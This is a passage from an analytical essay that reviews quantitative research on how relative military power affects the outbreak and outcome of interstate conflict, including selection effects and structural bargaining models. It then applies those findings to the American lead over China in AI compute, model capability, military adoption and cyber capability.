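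The results support each theory only in part. Balance-of-power theory correctly expects the stronger state to be more likely to start a confrontation, but it is wrong that parity is safer. Power transition theory is right that parity is more dangerous, but it expects a rising weaker state to start the confrontation. The regressions don't test that expectation properly because they include each year's power but not its growth, and most of the pairs are minor powers with no dominant position to contest.

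Both effects are small in absolute terms. For two neighbors that are not major powers, have capitals 1,000 kilometers apart and have been at peace for 20 years, the directed model gives each about a 0.40 percent chance of starting a confrontation that year if they are equally strong. If one is ten times as strong as the other, its chance is about 0.49 percent. By contrast, sharing a border multiplies the odds by 23. The presence of a major power triples them, and a capability advantage would have to be roughly 500,000 to one to have the same effect.

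The effect of a major power suggests that states' power matters, not only the ratio between them. *Gravitating toward War* borrows the "gravity model", in which interaction between two places increases with their size and decreases with the distance between them. Larger and more powerful states have both better means and stronger incentives to get into conflicts, and most research fails to take size properly into account. The article finds that lopsided pairs seem less prone to conflict, but that power itself raises the risk. When one state grows, the pair can therefore become both more lopsided and more prone to conflict.

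Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of conflict rises with the product of two states' capabilities to the power of 0.3 and falls with the ratio of the larger to the smaller to the power of 0.1. If A and B start out equal and A then grows tenfold, the first effect multiplies the risk by 2.0 and the second by 0.8, for a net increase of about 58 percent. If A had instead gained its advantage at B's expense, with the product unchanged, the risk would have fallen. A government therefore can't predict the effect of building up its own strength just from an estimate that preponderance reduces conflict.

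### Where parity comes from and where it applies

Parity might also be correlated with conflict without causing it. Douglas Gibler argued in 2017 that the association reflects how states entered the international system. When an empire breaks up, it often leaves several neighboring states of similar strength, which may also inherit unsettled borders. Bolivia and Paraguay, for example, fought the Chaco War of 1932–35 over a boundary that had been unclear since Spanish rule.

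Parity can appear to raise the risk of conflict even when it has no effect. Suppose 40 percent of evenly matched pairs of states have an inherited border dispute, compared with 10 percent of lopsided pairs. Suppose also that pairs with such a dispute start a confrontation in 3 percent of years and other pairs in 0.5 percent, whatever their balance of power. Evenly matched pairs will then have a confrontation in 1.5 percent of years and lopsided pairs in 0.75 percent. The rate is twice as high for evenly matched pairs only because more of them have border disputes.

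Comparing each pair of states with itself over time is one way to separate the explanations. If parity makes conflict more likely, two states should clash more often in years when their power is closer to equal. If a disputed border is the cause, they should clash until they settle it. But relative power usually changes slowly, so many pairs provide little to compare, and pairs that have never clashed provide nothing.

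Researchers may also be looking for parity in the wrong places. *Power, Parity, and Place* argues that studies miss the relationship between relative power and conflict because they leave out the loss-of-strength gradient, the economist Kenneth Boulding's term for how a state's strength declines with distance from home.

Suppose A has a CINC of 0.16 and B has 0.04, their capitals are 6,000 kilometers apart, and a state's usable strength halves with every 3,000 kilometers.

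| Place of the fighting | A's usable strength | B's usable strength | A's ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's capital | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Halfway | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| B's capital | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The ordinary capability ratio is 0.80, so a dataset would list A as preponderant, but in a dispute near B's territory the two are equal. Britain was in a similar position in 1982, when it had to retake the Falkland Islands, about 13,000 kilometers from home and within range of Argentine air bases.

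Most regressions already control for distance, including both in *The Balance of Power and War*. But this control only accounts for distant pairs of states fighting less often. It doesn't adjust the capability ratio, which stays at 0.80 wherever the dispute takes place.

Discounting strength by distance creates its own problem, because researchers have to choose the rate. If strength halves every 6,000 kilometers instead, A's ratio at B's capital is 0.67. The right rate presumably differs between a power with aircraft carriers and overseas bases and one without them, and between an infantry division and a missile. It has also changed a great deal since 1816. Trying several rates and reporting the one that fits best gives researchers another way to find support for either theory.

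### Expected shifts in power

All the measures so far describe power at one moment, but Fearon's commitment problem concerns expected changes in power. A state that expects to decline may fight now because its rival can't credibly promise to stay moderate once it is stronger. How large does the expected decline have to be?

Suppose A and B are dividing a territory that yields 1 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war keeps all of it for the rest of that time. A's chance of winning is 0.40 this year and will jump to p next year. If B fights now, it can expect 10 × 0.60, or 6, minus its cost of war. If it waits, the most that A can give it this year is everything, worth 1. After that, A will offer only what B could get by fighting in its weaker position, which is 9 × (1 − p) minus the same cost. B prefers to fight now if

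6 > 1 + 9 × (1 − p)

which holds when p is above 0.44. A jump of five percentage points is therefore enough to cause a war, even if A hands over the whole territory for the first year. Now suppose A's chance rises by half a point a year instead. B's loss from waiting one more year is always small enough for A to make up, and there is no reason to fight. The speed of the shift matters at least as much as its size.

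Researchers can't test this using the shift in power that later took place. If B attacks to stop A's rise and succeeds, the data will show a war and no rise. Wars also shift power by destroying the loser's army and industry. In their 2015 work on preventive war, Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson therefore measured the shift that states could have expected beforehand. They found that a larger expected shift made war more likely, as the theory predicts.

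This is better evidence than a correlation with realized changes, but a researcher's forecast is still a proxy for what a government believed. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's railways and rearmament program, and they may have feared a much larger shift than the one in the figures. An expected shift can also coincide with other causes of war. A fast-growing state often acquires new interests and quarrels, which could lead to fighting even if nobody was thinking about the future balance of power.

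The prospect of gaining power through war can matter too. Herrera and colleagues analyze wars that may end without a final victory but leave the winner with more military and political power. In their basic model, where the states can't renegotiate the peacetime division, the stronger side may attack even if its share of the benefits already matches its strength. Say it has 70 percent of both military and political power, half of all wars are indecisive, and winning an indecisive war would raise its political share by 10 points. The chance that it attacks is then

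0.5 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) × 2 × 0.1 = 0.04

or 4 percent, where Powell's model gives zero. The incentive disappears if wars are always decisive or if the two sides are equally strong.

Some of the sharpest expected shifts in power come from a single weapon or purchase, which trends in population and output can't predict. Egypt announced a large arms deal with Czechoslovakia in September 1955. Israel feared what the Egyptian army could do once it had absorbed the weapons, and attacked thirteen months later with Britain and France. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. No component of CINC would have reflected the nuclear program Israel was trying to stop, and the raid killed too few people to count as a war.

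## How selection hides the effect of power, and models that try to correct for it

Datasets of threats, disputes and crises leave out cases in which a state saw that it was weaker and either gave way after a private hint or never pressed its grievance. If power has most of its effect before a dispute is recorded, a study of the recorded cases can miss it.

Suppose a strong state wants something from each of 200 other states, 100 of them much weaker and 100 its equals. Of the weak states, 80 give way before anyone records a threat. The other 20 resist, and 8 of them concede later. Of the equals, only 30 give way before a threat is recorded. The other 70 resist, and 28 of them concede later.

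| | Weak targets | Equal targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give way before any recorded threat | 80 | 30 |
| Resist at first | 20 | 70 |
| Resist, then concede | 8 | 28 |
| Recorded success rate | 40% | 40% |
| True success rate | 88% | 58% |

A dataset of the 90 recorded cases would show no relationship between strength and success. Adding more crises of the same kind wouldn't change this, because both recorded rates would stay at 40 percent.

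This can happen because the least resolved targets in each group concede first. The strong state gets early concessions from the 80 least resolved weak targets but only the 30 least resolved equals. The weak targets that reach the dataset are therefore the most stubborn fifth of their group, while the equals that reach it are fairly typical of theirs. In this example, the stubbornness exactly offsets the weakness. If 6 of the 20 remaining weak targets had conceded instead of 8, their recorded concession rate would be 30 percent, and strength would seem to make concessions less likely.

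The same arithmetic shows how fragile Sechser's comparison of compellent threats is. If challengers with larger military budgets won about 94 unrecorded concessions and those with smaller budgets won none, counting them would raise the bigger spenders' success rate from 36 to 60 percent, the same as the smaller spenders'. That is a little over one concession a year worldwide between 1918 and 2001. Nobody knows the real number, but it could easily be that high.

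### Fearon's test on deterrence crises

*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) tested this kind of reasoning on crises in which one state, the defender, tries to protect another, its protégé, from a challenger. In the paper's model, the challenger first chooses whether to threaten the protégé. If it does, the defender either makes a counterthreat, for instance by mobilizing, or does not resist. The challenger then attacks or backs off. If it attacks, the defender fights or abandons the protégé. A leader who backs down after a public threat suffers political damage at home, called an audience cost, so less resolved states are more reluctant to make such threats.

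General deterrence works if the challenger never makes a threat, and immediate deterrence works if a challenger that has made one backs down when the defender responds. A defender that is visibly committed to its protégé will deter most challengers from making a threat. Those that make one anyway want the prize badly, so the defender's counterthreat will probably fail. Visible commitment should therefore correlate with success in general deterrence and failure in immediate deterrence.

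Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, uses this selection effect to explain a disagreement about how often deterrence works. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of those cases as real tests of deterrence and found at most two successes. They excluded most of the others because they doubted that the challenger or the defender was serious. In the remaining crises, a determined challenger expected the defender to fight, which is when a counterthreat is least likely to work.

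In this theory, a defender's military strength has two opposing effects on whether its counterthreats succeed. If the issue is fixed, only determined challengers confront a strong defender, so its counterthreats should fail more often. But challengers also choose the issue. They avoid issues a strong defender obviously values and probe where its interest is doubtful, so they back off when a firm response shows that it cares. If the two effects were about equal, the balance of forces would matter a great deal before crises but would seem not to matter within them. Fearon expected the choice of issue to have the larger effect, so that stronger defenders would succeed more often.

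He checked this on Huth and Russett's 58 crises, which go back to 1885. When a minor power challenged and a major power defended, the counterthreat worked in 18 of 20 cases (90 percent). It worked in 16 of the other 38 (42 percent; the article prints the total as 34, but its test statistic fits 38). Many of the 20 do look like probes. Libya, for example, threatened to go back into Chad in 1983, after France had withdrawn its troops and left an earlier Libyan advance unopposed. The usual explanation, that the challengers backed off because they were weaker, requires them to have overlooked the defender's strength when they made the threat and noticed it only after the defender responded.

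Only one of the 58 crises has a major power as challenger and a minor power as defender, although major powers have much more active foreign policies. Minor powers probably seldom defend a protégé against a major power. If so, most of the effect of major powers' advantage is missing from the data, because no crisis occurred when the minor power stayed out.

The pattern is similar for nuclear weapons. After 1945, counterthreats worked in 12 of 15 cases when the defender had nuclear weapons and in 2 of 9 when it did not. Yet Fearon found at most two cases in which a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger. He attributes the difference in success rates to what the crises were about. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders bordered the state it was protecting, while five of the nine others did, so challengers mostly tested nuclear powers over distant places.

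Interests provide a sharper test, because Fearon's theory and the usual one predict opposite signs for their effect. If a tie between defender and protégé makes the defender more likely to fight, challengers who can see the tie should take it into account, and the defender's counterthreat should be less likely to succeed.

| Tie between defender and protégé | Correlation with the defender fighting (24 crises) | Correlation with the counterthreat succeeding (58 crises) |
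| --- | --- | --- |
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Geographical closeness | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplies | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The sign reverses for every tie except trade, which is encouraging. But with 58 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and all those in the right-hand column are much weaker than that. In a regression with nine variables, the negative effect of alliances is statistically significant but implausibly large. It cuts the odds of success by a factor of more than a thousand, which suggests that nine variables are too many for these data. Huth and Russett had also reported a negative effect of alliances in 1984, so Fearon's theory explained a result that was already known.

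### What is left to cause a war

Gartzke goes further, arguing that wars result only from what states can't observe, which researchers mostly can't observe either. In his example, two states contest $100, and each has an even chance of winning it in a fight. Fighting would cost A $20 and B somewhere between nothing and $50, but only B knows its own figure. A demands $75, which B will accept only if fighting would cost it at least $25. Half of the possible opponents would refuse and fight, so whether war breaks out is a coin toss.

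A can do better by demanding less, because each refusal leads to a fight that costs it $20. A demand of $75 earns A $52.50 on average, while a demand of $65 earns $54.50, the most it can get. Opponents refuse the $65 demand, and war follows, 30 percent of the time. That chance depends on A's cost of fighting, which a researcher might be able to estimate. If fighting cost A $40 instead of $20, A would demand $55 and the chance of war would fall to 10 percent. Gartzke therefore overstates how unpredictable war has to be.

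His conclusion does hold up very well for relative strength, though. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, every possible B will give up $30 more. A then raises its demand by $30, to $95, and three in ten opponents still refuse, so the risk of war doesn't change. Someone studying which crises become wars would conclude that power is irrelevant, and would see its large effect only by studying the terms of settlements.

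Gartzke argues that every set of wars has a "shadow sample" of confrontations that looked the same beforehand but ended peacefully. A historian whose case study traces a war to certain conditions may describe them correctly and still not explain the war, because the same conditions were present in the peaceful cases. For the same reason, one peaceful counterexample doesn't refute the explanation.

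The winner of a war can still be predictable despite these selection effects. In the $100 example, the states fight because A misjudges B's costs, but that mistake doesn't change A's 80 percent chance of winning. This is consistent with tallies of wars, in which capability ratios predict the winner fairly well. But if the states had disagreed about A's chance of winning, wars would break out mainly where the visible capability figures were misleading, and a measure built on those figures would predict winners less well.

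### Estimating the bargaining and the fighting together

Structural estimation tries to correct for selection by modeling how cases arise as well as how they end. The researcher writes down a game, works out what each state would do for given values of the game's parameters, and calculates how probable the recorded choices are under those values. A computer then searches for the values that make the full set of recorded choices most probable.

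Kenkel and Ramsay (2025), in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, apply this to disputes between groups of states. They start from the premise that a coalition's power depends on its members' effort as well as their resources. The basic model is easiest to see in an earlier version, which they fitted to 2,295 disputes between 1816 and 2001 in *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (2016).

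In that version, side A proposes a division of the prize and side B accepts or refuses. Refusal means war, which costs each side an amount that the other side doesn't know in advance. Each state then chooses how much effort to put into the fighting, and effort has its own price. Side A's chance of winning is

p = (A's effectiveness × A's effort) / (A's effectiveness × A's effort + B's effectiveness × B's effort)

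Effectiveness, or the force multiplier, is how much fighting power a state gets from a unit of effort. The model calculates it from GDP, population and the quality of the armed forces. It calculates how burdensome effort is for a state from how democratic the state is and how much it depends on imports. Rivalry, shared borders and similar features of the pair determine how uncertain the two sides are about each other's war costs.

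When one state faces another, and each chooses the effort that serves it best, the formula becomes

p = (mA / cA) / (mA / cA + mB / cB)

where m is effectiveness and c is the price of a unit of effort. This has the same form as the capability ratio, but a state's strength is now its effectiveness divided by the price of its effort. If A is four times as effective as B but effort costs it twice as much, its chance of winning is 0.67 instead of 0.80. Rosen's power ratio of 1972, which multiplied strength by tolerance for losses, expresses nearly the same idea. The difference is that Kenkel and Ramsay estimate the price of effort from data on many disputes, so they don't have to guess it from how long a particular state held out.

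Very few disputes become wars, so the model also has to learn about strength from disputes that ended peacefully. It can do so because strength affects the bargaining. In this game each side spends p(1 − p) of the prize on effort, which is 0.25 for equals and 0.09 when p is 0.9. A war between equals is therefore more wasteful, and A makes a more cautious demand to avoid it. If private war costs average the full value of the prize, the game gives these probabilities:

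| How the dispute ends | A and B equally strong | A has a 0.9 chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without war | 91% | 80% |
| War, A wins | 4.5% | 18% |
| War, B wins | 4.5% | 2% |

A war that A wins is strong evidence that A is the stronger side, because such a war is four times as likely in the right-hand column. Each peaceful ending is weak evidence that the two sides are equal, and it would take about eleven of them to cancel the evidence from one victory by A.

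The peaceful disputes carry this information only if the game is right. The game implies that equals are less likely to fight, whereas Bremer found fewer wars in pairs where one state was overwhelmingly stronger. His evidence covers all pairs of states, not just those already in a dispute, so it doesn't refute the game. But if equals in a dispute do fight more, the peaceful disputes will push the estimates of strength in the wrong direction, and the model will still produce estimates with standard errors.

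Changes to the model have changed the answer. In 2016 Kenkel and Ramsay reported no discernible effect of economic and political characteristics on states' ability and willingness to wage war. The 2025 article adds audience costs and lets allies free ride on or compete with one another. It finds that demographic and economic characteristics matter most for military effectiveness, while regime type and geopolitical factors matter less. The newer model is more realistic and probably deserves more weight. Its finding suggests that latent power helps states win, even though the usual index combines the components of that power badly.

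Free riding complicates the old practice of adding up allies' capabilities. If victory benefits every ally equally, each has a reason to leave the fighting to the others. In the simplest case, where an ally's burden rises in proportion to its effort, the ally whose effort is most effective relative to that burden does all the fighting. In an invented example, Germany has a strength of 4, Britain 3 and the United States 8. Britain alone has a 43 percent chance of beating Germany. Adding the American strength to Britain's would raise that to 73 percent, but if Britain stops fighting once the United States joins, the chance of victory is 67 percent. If the American strength were only 3, American entry would not change the chance of victory.

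*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* uses its estimates to test the claim that both world wars would have gone quite differently if the United States had joined sooner, even if its allies had then left more of the fighting to it. The model recalculates every state's effort with the United States in the war from an earlier date. This can capture how allies respond to one another, but it is less suited to questions of timing. In 1939 the United States had the world's largest economy but fewer than 200,000 soldiers in its army, so a multiplier based mainly on population and wealth could easily exaggerate what the country might have done that year.

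### Wars that depend on who joins

A state considering war also has to guess who else will fight. *What Makes a World War?* (Ruggiero 2023) models a world of many countries in which one may attack an adversary and the others then decide whether to join. Since nobody knows for certain who will join, nobody knows the odds of victory. Ruggiero fits the model to 2,436 disputes from 1816 to 2014, split into four periods.

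Imagine an attacker that would win with probability 0.8 if a third country stayed out and 0.3 if it came to the target's aid, and whose losses from fighting would equal 0.4 of the prize's value. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of intervention is below 80 percent. When intervention is nearly certain, the attacker doesn't start a war, so a historian who studies only wars might conclude that countries seldom band together against the strong. This fits Ruggiero's results, in which greater inequality of power goes with larger wars because countries on the stronger side become more willing to join. He concludes only that attackers have no incentive to start wars in which other countries would join to balance against them, not that countries would never do so.

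Economic ties have a similar hidden effect in his estimates. They make outsiders less willing to join, which keeps wars smaller but also encourages attackers. Since the Cold War, however, ties have restrained both outsiders and attackers. He explains that the target often has more potential helpers than the attacker, so less joining usually means less opposition to the attacker. Part of that imbalance comes from his coding. He counts a relevant country that stayed out of a dispute as a potential helper of the attacker only if it was the attacker's ally or the target's rival. He puts every other bystander on the target's side, including those that would never have fought for either.

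Ruggiero also estimated what would happen in a conflict over Taiwan in each year since the Cold War, with Japan and the United States aligned with Taiwan and Russia with China. In these estimates, the United States becomes more willing to fight over time, Russia becomes less willing, and China gradually becomes less willing to attack. Removing all international trade makes war slightly more likely and slightly larger. No capability ratio between China and Taiwan could produce the decline in China's willingness to attack, because China's lead over Taiwan grew enormously over the same years.

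In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco use another structural model and conclude that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful, partly by discouraging opponents from starting disputes. A study of only the disputes already under way would miss this deterrent effect.

### When selection becomes an excuse

Someone who believes that power affects crisis outcomes can use selection to explain almost any result. If stronger states do better, the result fits the belief directly. If they do no better, or do worse, the believer can say that selection hid or reversed the effect. The selection argument therefore deserves credit only where it predicts something that would otherwise be surprising.

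Fearon's theory can be tested by its predictions that the signs for interests are reversed and that weak states challenge strong ones over peripheral issues. His prediction about the balance of forces is a much less useful test, because the ordinary view predicts the same sign. The nuclear evidence is mixed, since Suh found little sign that superiority protects a state from crises. Fearon's theory could still be consistent with this result if superiority leaves the number of crises unchanged but makes the issues at stake less important. Testing that would require measuring the importance of each issue before knowing how the crisis ended.

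Carroll and Kenkel's work sets another limit on how much selection can explain. If states had fully adjusted to the visible figures before each dispute, those figures should be of little use in predicting how it would end. Yet DOE scores, built from the same figures as CINC, predict outcomes far better than the capability ratio does. Some of the ratio's failure must therefore come from its formula, though selection may explain a good part of the rest.

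### What data on quiet concessions would show

The obvious remedy is to begin with disagreements instead of crises. A researcher would list what each government wanted from another, what it held at the start, what it got, and whether anyone made a threat. With the numbers in the first table, about 35 disagreements of each kind would be enough to reliably detect the difference between 88 and 58 percent. If strength had no effect, early concessions would be as common among equals as among weak targets, and the selection argument would fail.

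The Issue Correlates of War project partly does this by listing claims to territory, waters and rivers whether or not either side used force. But it lists a claim only after a government has stated it openly. It can therefore miss weak states that never state a claim because they expect a refusal, and strong states that get what they want in private meetings whose minutes stay closed for decades.

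Even a complete list of concessions would need careful interpretation, because states make concessions for many reasons. A government may grant a military base in return for aid, or give up a fishing ground because it now accepts the other side's legal case. To attribute such concessions to power, a researcher would want evidence that they increased after one side became visibly stronger, while the issue stayed the same.

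In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) measure one country's power over another by how credibly it could threaten to disrupt their trade. They find that when this power grows, the two countries negotiate more, which no dataset of military crises would record. More negotiation doesn't necessarily mean more concessions. They also find that countries build up this power when relations worsen and they expect disputes, so a study of the power's effects has to separate them from the effects of the worsening relations.

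## What the findings imply for an AI lead

The United States leads China in artificial intelligence by most measures, and both are far ahead of every other country. The size of the American lead depends heavily on which measure is used.

### Measures of the lead in late 2026

The gap is widest in compute, the processing power available for AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Ownership is even more uneven. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent and five American companies owned over 70 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

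The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The smuggled amount could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put the total between 1.6 and 2.9 million. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million.

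The lead looks much smaller when researchers compare the models themselves. They often express it as a lag, the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

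A lag also depends on the day it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best public American model with the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows each day until the next release, even if neither score changes. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

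The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

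These figures are easy to turn into capability ratios.

| Measure | United States | China | American ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | 70% | 5% | 0.93 |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 0.88 |
| Intelligence Index, October 2026 | 58 | 46 | 0.56 |
| Raschka's comparison, December 2026 | 368 | 337 | 0.52 |

An analyst could thus describe the same two countries as near parity or as more than ten to one. Dividing one country's figure by the two countries' total makes sense for compute, since a country with twice as many identical chips can do twice as many calculations, but not for most benchmark scores. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026), so a 100-point gap means 1.8 times the odds. This holds whether the scores are 1,100 and 1,000 or 100 and 0, but the first pair gives a ratio of 0.52 and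 the second a ratio of 1.

The capability ratio implied by a lead of a given number of months depends on how fast capability is growing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. That length has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the leading closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If task length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

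The United States isn't near the top in AI adoption, although the figures here don't measure adoption by armies. Microsoft estimates that 33.0 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the second quarter of 2026, which ranked the country 21st, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *微软报告*. The figure was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent in Singapore. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich 2026) cites both a McKinsey survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations used AI, and payment records showing that 55.9 percent of a sample of American businesses had paid for it.

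These measures were designed to compare chips, models and markets, and the model comparisons go back only a few years. Souva tested his weapons measure on 36 wars, but there have been far too few wars and crises since 2023 to test a gap in benchmark scores the same way. Anyone forecasting how an AI lead will affect a crisis therefore has to reason from older advantages.

### From a lead to usable force

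An AI lead produces military leverage only if the leader's armed forces can use it and using it improves their chance of winning. The rival must also believe this and prefer conceding to fighting. Even a large lead can fail at any of these steps.

Compute and model scores are forms of latent power, like steel and population. The historical evidence is fairly strong that turning latent power into usable power takes a lot of work, since skilled armies have beaten opponents with more resources.

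Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes a similar argument about economies. Ding argues that when a technology is general-purpose, meaning it has uses in almost every industry, the advantage goes to the country that spreads it most widely, which takes decades. Many other accounts say a country rises by inventing the newest technology and dominating the industry around it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, which it could do because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. If Ding is right, the adoption figures may matter more than a lead of several months at the frontier.

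Ding's book is about economic growth, so it bears only indirectly on war. He and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as the main precedent. They expect AI's military effects to be broad, to arrive slowly and to depend on a country's civilian industry and skills.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) adds that armed forces adopt an innovation more slowly when it requires them to reorganize. Britain had the first aircraft carriers with a full flight deck, yet by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were using carriers far more effectively.

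Slow adoption can outweigh a lead measured in months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's models are seven months behind. The leader's armed forces take 36 months to get a new model into use in their units, and the rival's take 24. The rival's units then have an equally good system 31 months after the leader develops its model, five months before the leader's own units do.

Some military uses of AI are already impressive, but not all of them depend on the best models. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes an American corps in which about 20 people using the Maven targeting software could match a cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, so this took years of work with the soldiers who used it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar,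 reports that software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight could raise hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This software runs on small, cheap chips inside the drone, so a country could have it even if it were well behind on every measure in the table.

Cyberattack is the most likely exception, because the model itself carries out much of the attack. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The gap looks smaller when measured in time. AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the best models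 of four months earlier on a set of narrow cyber tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3.

A model that trails the leader can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. The size of the gap between two sides matters less if each can already disable something the other needs. The US lead in nuclear weapons mattered less in 1962 because a few dozen Soviet missiles could already reach American cities.

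### From force to the odds of winning

There is reasonably good evidence that an advantage helps once an army can use it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the regression that Desch re-ran, a state's chance of winning a war rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when its share of the two sides' capabilities rises from half to about 73 percent, or 2.7 times as much as its enemy's. By that estimate, AI would have to be worth nearly as much as tripling a state's army, economy and population to improve its chances by the same amount.

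The regression uses spending per soldier as a rough measure of technology. With an advantage in that alone, a state would have to outspend its enemy about 17 to one per soldier to get the same improvement. Studies of battles offer more favorable evidence for specific advantages such as air superiority, at least against an enemy that adapts badly.

### What the rival believes

The rival acts on its own estimate of the leader's chance of winning, which could be far off. Anyone can read a benchmark score, but it is much harder to see whether the leader's armed forces can use the model behind it. Fearon and Gartzke argue that this kind of private information causes wars.

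The following illustration uses invented numbers. Two states start with even odds, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1 of the prize. One has an AI lead that would raise its chance of winning to 0.8 if it became usable force. The rival thinks that 30 percent likely, so its estimate is

p = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59

The bargaining range has moved from 0.40 to 0.60 up to 0.49 to 0.69, so the old and new ranges still overlap by more than half. If a demonstration then convinces the rival that the force is 90 percent likely to work, p rises to 0.77 and the range becomes 0.67 to 0.87, which doesn't overlap the original range.

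| | Before the demonstration | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival's belief that the force works | 30% | 90% |
| Leader's chance of winning, as the rival sees it | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Bargaining range | 0.49–0.69 | 0.67–0.87 |
| Least the leader gains if it already holds 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |

The last row assumes that both governments share the same uncertainty. Before the demonstration, war is worth 0.49 to the leader, slightly less than the half it already holds, so its threat to fight for more isn't credible. The rival needn't concede anything, even though AI has improved the leader's odds. Most of the bargaining value in this example comes from convincing the rival.

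The lead is more dangerous if the leader has tested the system in secret and knows that its chance of winning is 0.8. It then won't settle for less than 0.70, while the rival won't concede more than 0.69, so they fight. As in Fearon's account, announcing that the system works wouldn't help. After a convincing demonstration, the rival would concede up to 0.87, so both sides would accept a deal between 0.70 and 0.87.

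To raise the rival's belief that the force works from 30 to 90 percent, an event has to be 21 times as likely if the force works as if it doesn't: (0.9/0.1) / (0.3/0.7) = 21. A new benchmark record is about equally likely either way, so it should barely change the rival's belief. If a staged exercise would certainly go well with a force that worked, and half the time with one that didn't, a success would raise the rival's belief only to 46 percent and p to 0.64.

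Showing a capability also helps the rival counter it. A cyberattack reveals the flaw it uses, and an exercise shows the rival what it needs to hide from. If countermeasures cut the advantage from 0.3 to 0.1, then even a rival that is 90 percent sure the system works puts p at 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.59 again. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long discuss this trade-off and why states show some secret capabilities and hide others.

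The historical evidence on this step is thin because the datasets record soldiers and weapons but rarely what governments believed about them. The 1991 Gulf War is a useful case. M. Taylor Fravel's *Active Defense* (2019) traces China's new military strategy of 1993 to what its officers saw American forces do to Iraq. Although this demonstration was unusually persuasive, China kept its claim to Taiwan and spent the next decades building missiles to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance.

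### From belief to concession

A rival that believes it would probably lose may still refuse to give way. Challengers with bigger military budgets got full compliance less often than those with smaller ones, and the American nuclear monopoly brought few visible concessions. This evidence is consistent, but selection effects make its strength hard to judge. A target may also resist because it expects more demands, and this problem could be severe with AI. If a rival thinks that conceding now will give the leader time to pull further ahead, it will find a promise to stop making demands hard to believe.

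Compute can also give leverage without fighting. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Washington can offer or withhold chips, which is closer to the trade power that Liu and Yang measure than to a threat of war. The record of capability ratios provides little evidence about this kind of leverage, but a recent episode suggests that it has limits. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which American industry needs, and within weeks each government had suspended some of its restrictions for a year.

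### Does the older record apply?

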